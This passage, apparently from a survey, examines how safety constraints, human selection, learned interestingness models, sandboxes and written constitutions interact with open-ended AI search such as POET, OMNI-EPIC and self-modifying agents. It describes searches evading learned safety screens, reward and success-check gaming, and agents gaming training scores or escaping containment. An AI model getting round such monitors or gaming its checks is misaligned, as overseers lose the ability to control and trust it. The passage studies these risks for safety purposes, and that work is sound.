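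Woolley and Stanley expected critics to blame the algorithm or the measure of similarity. They reply that the algorithm had already produced every target. They argue that a better measure of similarity would have made the results worse, because the eye's early ancestors looked nothing like an eye and would have scored even lower.

The comparison is still uneven. Woolley and Stanley chose the skull after Picbreeder users had found it without looking for it, and then made that exact image the program's target. They acknowledge that even a person would find it virtually impossible to breed the skull again from scratch. The experiment therefore shows that searching for the skull directly fails, but not that searching without a target finds it reliably. Wang and colleagues' comparison of POET with direct optimization has a similar weakness.

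Woolley and Stanley answer that we should judge a search by whether it keeps producing interesting things, not by whether it can repeat one of them. This standard is reasonable, but it weakens the argument against constraints. If no particular product matters, a rule that happens to block the route to the skull does little harm, as long as the search can still reach other interesting pictures.

Picbreeder is also a partial counterexample to the claim that nobody can recognize stepping stones. Its users couldn't foresee the skull, but they kept the crescent and the doughnut because they liked those images. There would have been no safety reason to remove either one.

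### From objectives to constraints

These experiments are about objectives, and a constraint usually removes much less than an objective does. The program aiming for the skull kept only the images that most resembled it. A rule against pictures of weapons would have left nearly every image that didn't show one.

The cost of a rule depends on how many routes lead to something valuable. Suppose a rule removes 5% of all candidates, and stepping stones are neither more nor less likely to be removed than anything else. A route of 74 steps then stays completely open with probability

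0.95^74 ≈ 0.022.

If there is only one such route, the rule will almost certainly block it. With 200 independent routes, there is about a 99% chance that at least one stays open. The chance would be lower in practice because real routes share many of their steps.

Lenski's bacteria suggest that some results can be reached by many more routes than others. All twelve populations became fitter, but only one evolved the ability to live on citrate. A safety constraint may therefore do little to prevent the results that most runs would reach anyway, but much more to prevent the rare ones that advocates of open-ended search value most.

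A skill may also be both dangerous and useful. An agent that learns to find flaws in software could help repair it or attack it. A rule that removes every agent with this skill would remove useful stepping stones at a much higher rate than, say, a rule against walkers that damage their own joints.

### Where the rule applies

A developer can restrict which designs the search may try, which may survive and reproduce, or which may be released. The grid below shows how these restrictions differ. Each cell is a possible design, and a mutation moves the search one cell up, down, left or right. The designs in column 3 are dangerous.

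| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | start | · | forbidden | · | · |
| **B** | · | · | forbidden | · | · |
| **C** | · | · | forbidden | · | goal |

Every route from the start to the goal passes through column 3, although the goal itself is safe.

The search never leaves the first two columns if it is not allowed to try a forbidden design. This rule gives the most protection, but the developer needs a way to tell that a design is dangerous without running it.

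A search that may try forbidden designs but must discard them before they reproduce still can't reach the goal. The developer learns what those designs do but takes on the risk of running them. POET uses this kind of rule to admit obstacle courses, running a walker on a course before deciding whether to reject it. Charles Ofria used the same kind of rule against fast replicators, and his digital organisms evolved to evade it.

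If the rule applies only to *release*, the search can cross column 3 and reach the goal. The developer then has to keep the dangerous designs contained and check that the final design hasn't inherited whatever made its ancestors dangerous.

Human institutions also restrict research at different points. Ecoffet and colleagues mention computer security researchers, who look for flaws in software but try to disclose them responsibly. Biodefence researchers also have to decide which experiments are responsible to conduct at all.

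A search can sometimes reach the goal despite a ban on trying or reproducing certain designs, because a large enough mutation could jump from column 2 to column 4. But such jumps can be very rare. Suppose reaching column 4 takes two changes, and each occurs independently in one mutation out of 100. A search that can keep the intermediate design needs about 100 attempts for each change, or 200 in total. A search that has to make both changes at once needs about 10,000. With three changes, the figures are 300 and one million.

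This also happens in training on a fixed task, where a rule against unsafe intermediate policies can prevent the optimizer from reaching a better policy that is safe. But there, developers can see the loss in the final score. In an open-ended search, they can repeat the run under different rules and compare how much variety each run produces, but variety is only a rough proxy for value.

### When a constraint helps

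Some constraints make an open-ended search work better. Lehman and Stanley removed two of the outer walls from their harder maze, so that robots could drive out into empty space. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, because a robot could always reach a new position by driving a little further out. The goal-directed search succeeded in 2.

They later proposed *minimal criterion novelty search* to deal with this problem. The search selects only from candidates that meet some basic requirement, such as staying inside the maze, and it still favours the most novel of these.

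The system in Jonathan Brant and Kenneth Stanley's *Minimal Criterion Coevolution* (2017) evolves mazes together with the agents that solve them, and selects them only by whether they meet a requirement for reproducing. It has no archive of past behaviours and no measure of novelty, yet a single run produced a broad range of mazes and of successful paths through them. A rule about what may reproduce can therefore allow a lot of variety, at least when the rule is easy to meet in many ways.

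The most informative experiment varied how demanding the rule was. *How the Strictness of the Minimal Criterion Impacts Open-Ended Evolution* (Soros, Cheney and Stanley, 2016) describes a simulated world called Chromaria, whose inhabitants are small coloured shapes. Each one must travel to ground with colours similar to its own body and plant itself there. Every creature that does this can reproduce, and its body becomes part of the landscape. The researchers changed only how closely the colours had to match, ran each world for 350,000 reproductions, and measured variety by sorting the creatures into 216 colour groups.

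| Required match | Runs | Average number of colour groups filled | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 51 | The world hardly changed |
| 87.5% | 20 | 178.5 | Steady, coherent change |
| 75% | 10 | 216 | The widest range of behaviour |
| None | 10 | 216 | Creatures stopped planting and evolution stagnated |

Raising the required match from 87.5% to 95% cut variety by more than two thirds, so a constraint that is too strict can largely defeat the purpose of the search. But without any requirement, every run eventually stagnated. Creatures reproduced no matter what they did, and crashing into walls became common.

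Soros and colleagues also found that the share of creatures allowed to reproduce is a poor measure of how strict a criterion is. Planting became more successful over time in every world that had a requirement, including the strictest. So even if most candidates pass a safety rule, that doesn't show that the rule barely restricts the search. The population may have settled into the small region where passing is easy.

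However, Chromaria's colour-matching requirement was not a safety rule, and removing it was probably so damaging because nothing else gave creatures a reason to do anything. In a search that already rewards agents for completing tasks, removing a ban on dangerous behaviour would not have the same effect. The experiment is better evidence that strictness matters than that safety rules improve a search.

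### Keeping the rule-breakers

Another approach is to let candidates that break the rules reproduce, but keep them separate from the rest. The idea comes from ordinary optimization, where Steven Kimbrough and his co-workers developed a genetic algorithm with two populations, one for candidates that satisfy the constraints and one for those that don't. It selects valid candidates for quality and invalid ones for how nearly they satisfy the constraints. Offspring join whichever population they qualify for, so a valid candidate can have invalid ancestors.

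In *Enhancements to Constrained Novelty Search*, Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius adapted this to novelty search and used it to generate maps for strategy games. When a map must meet many requirements to be playable, it is hard to find a large and varied set of playable maps. They developed two methods, both of which select playable maps for novelty. One selects unplayable maps for being nearly playable, while the other selects them for novelty too. Under certain conditions, these methods produced larger and more varied sets of playable maps than existing algorithms, though which method worked best depended on the circumstances. The same researchers examine the question further in *Constrained Novelty Search*.

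Khalifa, Lee and colleagues, in *Talakat*, combined the idea with quality-diversity search to design levels for "bullet hell" games, in which players dodge huge numbers of projectiles.

In the grid, a two-population search could cross column 3, because the forbidden designs would survive and reproduce in their own population. A developer can therefore enforce a strict rule on the results without applying it to their ancestors. An unplayable map can't hurt anyone, but using this method on dangerous agents would mean deliberately maintaining a breeding population of them, and selecting for novelty within that population would make it more varied. Whether this is acceptable depends almost entirely on how well the agents are contained.

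### Rules that leave room to grow

Sheth and colleagues suggest limiting the search to behaviour within some distance ε of behaviour known to be safe. If the set of known safe behaviours never changes, the search will probably run out of important new behaviours to find. If developers add each new behaviour that passes their tests to the set, the permitted region can grow, and after n additions it may extend as far as nε from where it began.

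Mistakes can accumulate. If each approval has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that 50 in a row are correct is 0.99^50, or about 61%. A growing region also can't cross a band of forbidden designs wider than ε, so growing the region doesn't solve the problem in the grid.

They also propose a complexity budget, which limits how much each product may differ from the one before. This need not restrict where the search ends up, since many small changes can add up to a large one. The budget mainly slows the search, which gives overseers more time to understand what it produces.

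### Finding good things without ever trying a dangerous one

None of these approaches addresses the hardest case, in which running a dangerous candidate even once does harm. For example, a robot can break itself on its first attempt at a new movement. Ecoffet and colleagues call this challenge *selective discovery*. They ask how far a search can avoid dangerous regions, and what trade-offs this requires at a given level of confidence. In 2020 they proposed two benchmarks to measure this, but reported no results for either.

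The more elaborate benchmark would use the Innovation Engine, the picture-evolving program. The experimenter would give the search a list of desired categories and a list of forbidden ones. The search would have to find high-scoring pictures for all the desired categories without ever discovering one for a forbidden category, and it could control only which pictures reproduce. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that it might use relationships between the categories' meanings, for instance by breeding from fewer pictures of tools if weapons were forbidden.

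In the simpler benchmark, novelty search would have to find as many different behaviors as possible without ever testing one that crashes into a wall. This rule is stricter than the one in the picture benchmark because a single crash means failure. In the picture benchmark, the search may still produce poor examples of forbidden categories, and it could use a rising score as a signal to turn back.

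The simpler benchmark would be very hard to meet. Novelty search took about 35,000 attempts on average to solve Lehman and Stanley's harder maze. A 95% chance of making that many attempts without a crash requires a crash risk of at most about one in 680,000 per attempt. The search would need to predict crashes very accurately while choosing the behaviour least like anything it had tried, for which predictions are usually least reliable.

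The stepping-stone argument implies that safety constraints not only block useful results but are also less effective at preventing dangerous ones. Nobody can tell which harmless-looking candidate will lead to a dangerous one, just as nobody can tell that a doughnut will lead to a skull. A rule that removes only candidates that already look dangerous keeps their ancestors, so the search may keep returning to the edge of the forbidden region. A rule that also removes the ancestors would have to be broad, and would probably block many more of the useful results.

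In 2026, Sheth and colleagues still listed safety benchmarks designed for open-ended AI among the things that researchers need to develop.

### Speed, novelty and safety

Sheth and colleagues claim more generally that open-ended AI faces a trilemma between speed (how quickly a system generates artifacts), novelty (how original they are) and safety (keeping to constraints and avoiding harm). They write that improving any two "necessarily degrades the third", and they describe the trade-off as structural.

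They assert this without proof, and it doesn't follow from their definition of open-endedness, which includes neither speed nor harm. The trilemma also has counterexamples if taken literally. Suppose half of a generator's output consists of copies of one dangerous design. Removing the copies and using the time to make new, harmless designs would improve speed, novelty and safety together.

The caption of their diagram makes the weaker claim that a system cannot *maximize* all three at once. This is more plausible because it applies only to systems with no such waste left to remove, but it also needs an argument.

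Their evidence comes from OpenClaw, the agent program that deleted a user's email. Within 60 days of its launch, it reportedly had more than 300,000 users and a public registry of more than 5,400 add-on skills. A security audit found 512 vulnerabilities. OpenClaw grew quickly and had serious security problems, but without a comparable system that grew more slowly, these figures don't show that speed caused the problems, much less that every fast-growing system must have them.

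Sheth and colleagues also use "speed" in two senses. They define it as the rate of producing new artifacts, but later say that speed and reliability matter more than novelty for self-driving cars. There they mean how quickly the car responds, which doesn't require producing anything new.

There is a narrower trade-off if the time for checking is limited. Suppose a team has 100 hours a week for reviews. If each artifact takes two hours to check properly, the team can approve at most 50 a week. If more novel artifacts take five hours each, the limit falls to 20. To keep approving 50, the team would need 250 hours a week or would have to review less thoroughly.

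This version is reducible, because better tools could lower c and more reviewers could raise H. It also applies to developers who train on fixed tasks, whenever their products need checking. Open-ended search makes it worse to the extent that it produces more and stranger artifacts.

Sheth and colleagues conclude from the trilemma that developers should decide openly how much safety to trade for novelty or speed, because research projects otherwise tend to favour novelty and speed. This advice doesn't depend on the trilemma being a law. More freedom may be acceptable in art and games, while drug discovery may call for slower and more conservative exploration.

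### Objections to putting safety first

Sheth and colleagues also consider whether open-ended systems may regulate themselves, since groups of agents sometimes develop cooperation without anyone imposing it. They argue that coordinated agents are not necessarily safe, and that cooperation in a controlled experiment may not last in a long or weakly constrained run. Floreano and Keller's robot experiments support this argument, because their robots' cooperation depended on the rewards available.

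Others see open-ended search mainly as a way to make AI safer, for example by generating varied attacks to test a model. Sheth and colleagues agree that this is an important benefit but say safety analysis is still needed, because the same methods can also produce failures that are harder to predict. Both points can be true, since a search that looks for weaknesses in a frozen model raises fewer problems than one that keeps changing the agent people use.

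The most sceptical view is that attempts to constrain open-ended systems may fail or restrict them so much that the benefits disappear, and that too much caution could delay valuable scientific work. Sheth and colleagues reply that they don't want to constrain development broadly, and that identifying risks early could prevent serious failures and regulatory overreaction.

That reply doesn't address whether constraints would work. How well it fits the rest of their case depends on where the constraints apply. They say in the paper's title that safety must precede *deployment*, which would restrict release and leave the route through the grid open. But when they state their position, they say the risks must be addressed before further *development*, which could restrict the search itself.

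## Ways of steering and containing an open-ended search

Whether constraints can work depends partly on how developers can apply them. Researchers have tried several methods on real searches, mostly to make the searches more productive. They have proposed other methods but not tried them.

### People who choose the parents

In interactive evolution, a person instead of a scoring rule chooses which candidates the program breeds from, as users did on Picbreeder. The main limit is fatigue, which typically ends a person's session after only 10 to 20 generations.

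Woolley and Stanley (2014), in *A Novel Human-Computer Collaboration*, let novelty search do most of the work between human choices. Their users evolved robots for the two mazes in which novelty search had first beaten goal-directed search. Each screen showed the paths of 12 robots. After selecting some of them, a user could ask for ordinary offspring, for a short novelty search that started from the selected robots, or for an optimizer that brought them closer to the goal. Six users, all familiar with evolutionary algorithms, solved each maze five times. In the harder maze, the averages were:

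| Method | Robots tested | Human choices |
|---|---|---|
| Person with novelty search | 7,481 | 32 |
| Person without novelty search | 24,447 | 1,180 |
| Novelty search alone | 33,320 | 0 |
| Optimizer rewarded for following the correct route | 26,954 | 0 |

The users could see the way through the maze. The optimizer in the last row in effect had the same information, but it needed more than three times as many robots.

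The experiment measured efficiency, and its results are less encouraging for safety. A user who made 32 choices from screens of 12 robots saw about 400 of the nearly 7,500 robots that the program ran. The user can refuse to breed from a robot that hits walls, but the background search may already have run many others like it, so this kind of human selection gives no protection when a single trial can do harm.

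Ecoffet and colleagues suggest that people could also change the incentives during a run, stop a problematic agent, or breed from the products afterwards. They ask which kinds of human input provide the most leverage. In POET, for example, one person spending ten seconds on each contest between walkers could judge all of the roughly 19,000 in a run in about 53 hours, but judging the 10,000 or so altered networks scored at every training step at the same rate would take 28 hours per step. Ten seconds is long enough to see a walker fall, but probably too short to find out what a more capable agent is trying to do.

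*Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) takes another approach to fatigue, using the user's preferences to confine a quality-diversity search to one part of the range of possible behaviours.

### Models of what people find different

A model trained on human judgments could replace some of the choices that designers make by hand. For example, the designers of a quality-diversity search normally specify what counts as a different kind of result. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses such a model to define those differences instead.

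A judge sees three results and decides whether the second or the third is more like the first. The program then learns to place results on a map so that similar ones are close together. If z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three positions, and the judge found the first two more alike, the program tries to reduce the penalty

L = max(0, m + D(z₁, z₂) − D(z₁, z₃)),

where D is distance and m is a chosen margin. With a margin of 1 and distances of 2 and 2.5, the penalty is 0.5. It falls to zero once the less similar result is at least 1 further away than the more similar one. Areas of this map then serve as the niches of the search.

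In a test with a robotic arm, where a program simulated the judge, this method scored 72.5 for the quality and variety of everything it found, compared with 74.8 for a search given the correct map. Learning the map only once, from random early solutions, lowered the score to 54.5. Ding and colleagues also used the method to generate varied images, with a model trained on human judgments supplying the comparisons. People preferred these images to those from ordinary sampling by 58.4% to 31.9%. *Diversity from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes a similar method.

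These judges assess only what is different, not what is acceptable. A robot that carries a cup gently and one that throws it would look very different, so the search would keep both. A developer could instead collect judgments of approval, as companies do when they train language models. The robotic arm results suggest that a model trained on those judgments would need regular updates, because judgments about early products were a poor guide to later ones. Ordinary training has this problem too, but it is worse in a search meant to move beyond its early products. Ding and colleagues found that the search did better when the map more accurately predicted judgments it had not learned from, so developers could track that accuracy and collect more judgments when it drops.

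### OMNI

An environment generator also has to choose among endless tasks that an agent could learn but that nobody cares about, such as laying out cutlery in slightly different ways. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, leave this choice to a language model, on the theory that it has absorbed human ideas of what is interesting from human writing. They call it a model of interestingness. Their basic loop has four steps:

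1. The program regularly tests the agent and calculates its learning progress on each task, meaning how much its success rate has recently changed. A fall counts as well as a rise, so the agent also returns to tasks it is forgetting.
2. A language model receives a list of the tasks that the agent does well. It predicts which other tasks people would find interesting to learn next.
3. The program gives each task a weight based on learning progress, and multiplies the weights of boring tasks by 0.001.
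4. It picks training tasks at random according to these weights, trains the agent, and repeats the process.

The researchers tried this in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks with 90 boring ones, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that the agent could never complete. Agents that practised tasks at random learned 4 tasks. Agents whose tasks were chosen by learning progress alone learned 55, and adding the language model raised this to 82, including 14 of the 15 interesting ones. The language model did almost as well as a filter that used the researchers' own labels for which tasks were interesting. However, the researchers had decided in advance that repetition was boring.

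In a simulated kitchen, GPT-4 proposed tasks for an agent and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The agent learned 13 tasks, compared with 2 when a program added random tasks and used learning progress to choose among them. Some of this advantage probably came from GPT-4 proposing easier tasks, since the random ones could require up to ten sequential steps.

### OMNI-EPIC

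Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, extended the method so that language models write the whole environment, including the reward. This is closer to a complete AI-generating algorithm than POET or XLand. The loop works as follows:

1. An archive stores every task that agents have learned or failed to learn, each as an English description with computer code. It starts with three tasks.
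2. The program picks a task at random and retrieves others like it. A language model reads them and describes a new task that should be interesting and learnable.
3. A language model writes code for the simulated world, the reward, the end of the episode and a separate success check. If the code doesn't run, it gets up to five attempts to fix it.
4. A language model compares the new task with similar ones in the archive, and the program discards the task if it isn't interestingly new.
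5. A simulated robot trains on the task, starting from a network that mastered a similar one.
6. If the success check passes, the task joins the archive as a success. If not, a language model revises the task a limited number of times before the program records a failure.

Faldor and colleagues trained no agents in their longest run, which had 200 iterations, and assumed that agents would master every task. They also trained agents in five short runs. In one, agents completed 16 tasks and failed 6. Variety and progress were greater with the archive and the judgments of interest than without them, and progress had not levelled off when the runs ended. But the 50 people in a user study agreed with the success check only 72.7% of the time. If the check was equally unreliable for successes and failures, about four of those 16 successes are doubtful, and later agents may have inherited networks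 from them.

A person who reads only the task descriptions could miss ways the code differs from them, as it does in one task from the long run. In the description, the robot must clear debris from a construction site by picking up one piece at a time and putting it in the correct bin, while avoiding two moving vehicles. In the code, touching a piece counts as picking it up. The bins are solid boxes, and pushing a piece against the right one counts as putting it in. The code doesn't enforce the limit of one piece at a time. The robot loses 1 point for each time step it is hitting a vehicle and gains 10 for each piece it delivers, and collisions don't affect the success check.

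Faldor and colleagues think a separate success check is harder to game than the reward, because the agent doesn't learn from it directly. But in this task the check uses the same record of delivered pieces as the reward, so it would be wrong in the same way.

### Can the same model screen for safety?

OMNI-EPIC has no safety check, but a developer could easily add one by asking a language model whether each proposed task is safe to learn. The check would probably catch tasks with openly harmful descriptions. It would miss the gap between description and code in the construction task unless the model also examined the code carefully, and it would miss tasks that are harmless alone but teach something dangerous in combination.

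Judging whether a task is interesting does not establish whether it is safe. In the kitchen, GPT-4 suggested that the agent learn to pick up a knife and slice a potato. These are sensible next steps, but new, learnable and worthwhile skills can still be dangerous in other settings. Sheth and colleagues warn that models of interestingness may be misaligned with human values and favour products that are novel but misleading.

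A preference for interesting tasks could weaken existing safeguards. Suppose an agent has learned to avoid fragile objects but begins to forget. Choosing tasks by learning progress would bring that task back, but a language model might label it boring because the agent has already practised it, which would reduce the task's weight to a thousandth.

A weight of 0.001 is also too high for a dangerous task. If 15 other tasks each have a weight of 1, the dangerous task will come up about 67 times in a million choices, so a safety screen would need to set its weight to zero.

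A more serious problem is that the search may learn to get past the screen. Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to show faults once a search optimizes against it, for example if someone trains the task generator to produce tasks the model rates as interesting. OMNI and OMNI-EPIC don't train their generators this way, but OMNI-EPIC bases new tasks on archived ones, which may be enough to spread a screen's mistakes.

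If 10% of new tasks are unsafe, and the screen passes 2% of unsafe tasks and 90% of safe ones, only about 0.25% of the tasks that pass are unsafe. But the generator might base further tasks on an unsafe one that passed. If half of these new tasks are unsafe, and half of the unsafe ones pass because they share whatever misled the screen, about 36% of the tasks that pass are unsafe. Charles Ofria's digital organisms got past his test for fast replicators in much the same way. A learned judge can also fail like this in ordinary training, but there its mistakes don't usually determine which tasks come next.

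Zhang and colleagues propose continuing to correct the model with human feedback. They did not test this in *OMNI*, and feedback about what people find interesting would not fix a blind spot about safety unless somebody also asked them about safety.

### Learning the incentives

All of these methods use human judgment to guide a search whose effects are hard to foresee. Ecoffet and colleagues propose training a controller to learn how incentives affect the outcome of an open-ended search. The controller would receive an exact specification of the ideal objective and choose explicit incentives for the search. After the search ran, the experimenters would score the resulting agents on that objective, and the controller would learn from the score. In a simulated ecosystem, for example, it might learn which creatures to breed to produce a particular kind of descendant.

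In ordinary training, experimenters usually build the aim directly into the incentives, so they have little need for such a controller. In an open-ended search, the controller would let them test their guesses about incentives. Ecoffet and colleagues presented the idea in 2020 without results, citing earlier work on evolving learning rules as a related first step. They also suggested a simpler version, in which experimenters vary a search's settings widely and look for settings that reliably change the outcome.

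Training the controller could take a very large amount of computation, because each complete search gives it only one data point. Three incentives with five possible settings each make 125 combinations, and ten repetitions of each would require 1,250 searches. That is feasible in a small artificial world but impractical for a system that trains for a month.

The controller would also optimize the aim exactly as written. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves the specification problem unsolved, because someone still has to write the aim in code. They also give reasons to be humble about steering complex systems. An attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia devastated wildlife without solving the intended problem. The people behind those projects had one attempt, so a controller trained on many searches would have an advantage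 over them. That advantage would hold only if the real search behaved like the practice ones.

### Sealed worlds

Developers who cannot steer a search reliably can still keep it away from anything it could damage. POET's walkers could fall without hurting anyone because their actions had no effect outside a simulator. *Agents of Change* (2025) describes similar precautions for language-model agents that rewrite their own prompts and code to get better at the board game Settlers of Catan. The researchers ran the code in a sandbox, reviewed all of it by hand and gave it no access to outside systems.

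Reviewing code by hand is practical for one board game. *Hyperagents* (2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine so that agents can also change how they modify themselves, and warns that such systems could evolve far faster than people can audit them. The researchers ran their experiments in a sandbox and recorded every prompt, tool call and code change. They hid the final test tasks from the agents, but note that agents could still game the score they train on. They also expect sandboxes and controlled evaluations to become harder to maintain, and perhaps infeasible, as these systems become more capable.

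Some experiments are less contained than they appear because they use commercial language models over the internet. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that guide their behaviour. To check that a new version would refuse harmful requests, GPT-5.1 independently wrote requests for instructions on making weapons. The new version refused and no harm resulted, but the requests triggered a content-policy warning from OpenAI. Faldor and colleagues would eventually like OMNI-EPIC to download, install and modify simulators, which would require another connection to the outside world.

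Isolation may also have a drawback. *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) argues that a society of AI agents cannot keep evolving in complete isolation and also remain as safe as it was at the start. If this is right, sealing off the agents protects everyone outside, but the agents themselves become less safe as they evolve. The decline in Absolute-Zero's safety as it trained on its own data fits this argument, although that system was a single model, not a society.

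### The reality gap

A sealed world provides no protection once a developer takes an agent out of it. Ecoffet and colleagues think that many near-term risks of open-ended search will come from agents that work in simulation and fail unexpectedly in the real world. Researchers call the difference between simulation and the real world the reality gap. Robots that train on fixed tasks face it too, but testing the results of an open-ended search takes more equipment and labor. To test POET's walkers properly, researchers would need a physical robot and many obstacle courses built by hand. If the agents had learned among other agents, researchers would need many robots.

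Ecoffet and colleagues suggest training agents in one simulator and using a second, more accurate one to represent reality. With POET, researchers could change physical constants such as gravity or friction, or rebuild the courses in a more realistic physics engine. They could then measure how much performance drops and whether a little further training restores it.

Testing walkers in a second simulator would be an easy way to find those that depend on a quirk of the first, as OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents did when they surfed on boxes. It would not reveal mistakes that both simulators share, and it would do little to expose proxy goals. If the cheese is always in the corner, an agent that has learned to go to the corner will still reach it under better physics. To expose proxy goals, the second simulator would have to vary what the goal looks like and where it is, as well as how objects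 move.

Developers would also have to keep the second simulator out of the search, as with any safety test. If they used it to choose which agents to keep, they would need a third simulator to estimate how those agents would perform in reality.

### Limits on change

Sheth and colleagues propose a complexity budget, which would slow a search so that overseers could keep up. They offer it as a direction for research and report no experiments.

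POET already has a similar limit, because each new course is a small variation on an earlier one. But the limit applied only to the courses, so the walkers could still change abruptly. On the unchanged flat course, for example, an upright walker replaced the crouching one in a single step. A budget meant to protect people would have to cover the agents' behaviour as well as their tasks.

It would also need a good measure of change, because editing one line of a program can have a larger effect than rewriting a hundred. A map learned from human comparisons, like Ding and colleagues', could measure how different two behaviours look to people. But two agents can look alike in every test and still behave differently elsewhere.

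*When LLMs Modify Themselves* included budgets, but these limited the effort spent on a change rather than its size. Each round of rewriting could use at most 50 test conversations and 20 drafts. Across 54 runs, the models rarely came close to these limits, so the experiment provides little evidence about what a stricter budget would do.

### Written principles

Sheth and colleagues also propose written principles that the system should never violate, whatever else changes. They suggest that language models could reason about whether an action complies, but acknowledge that no set of rules covers every unsafe behaviour. Such principles could apply to a language model that invents tasks or an agent that rewrites its own code, but not to a POET walker, which doesn't process language. Plain-language rules also don't depend on a particular design. This may help with self-evolving agents, whose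 architectures differ so much that Shao and colleagues found it difficult to propose a single safety framework for them.

Developers have begun to build such rules into self-modifying systems. During training, *ANCHOR* (2026) gives an agent a list of prohibited actions, such as writing code for cyberattacks or trying to escape the training environment. A separate supervisor model analyses the agent's past behaviour and adds feedback to the agent's instructions. The agent must consider this feedback before it acts.

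*Ouroboros* (2026) describes a coding agent with a written constitution, five of whose principles cannot be deleted or demoted. One of these forbids silently cutting the constitution from the agent's working memory, which addresses the kind of failure that led the OpenClaw agent to delete a user's email. Several models also review each change the agent makes to itself, but the system skips its broader review of the whole codebase in a mode that uses less context.

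An agent can still break rules that are in its context. The cautionary prompts that Shao and colleagues tested, for example, only partly restored safety. Those prompts were brief, and a detailed constitution with outside review may work better.

The Ouroboros agent is allowed to rewrite its own code and prompts, whereas ordinary language models, which also learn from written principles, don't normally rewrite the software that applies them. Protecting a principle's wording is not enough if the agent can change how the rest of the system interprets it, so much depends on whether the reviewing models notice such changes. The constitution also says that the operator can always shut the agent down, restore an earlier version or replace it. To guarantee this, the developers have to keep the controls outside the code that the agent can change.
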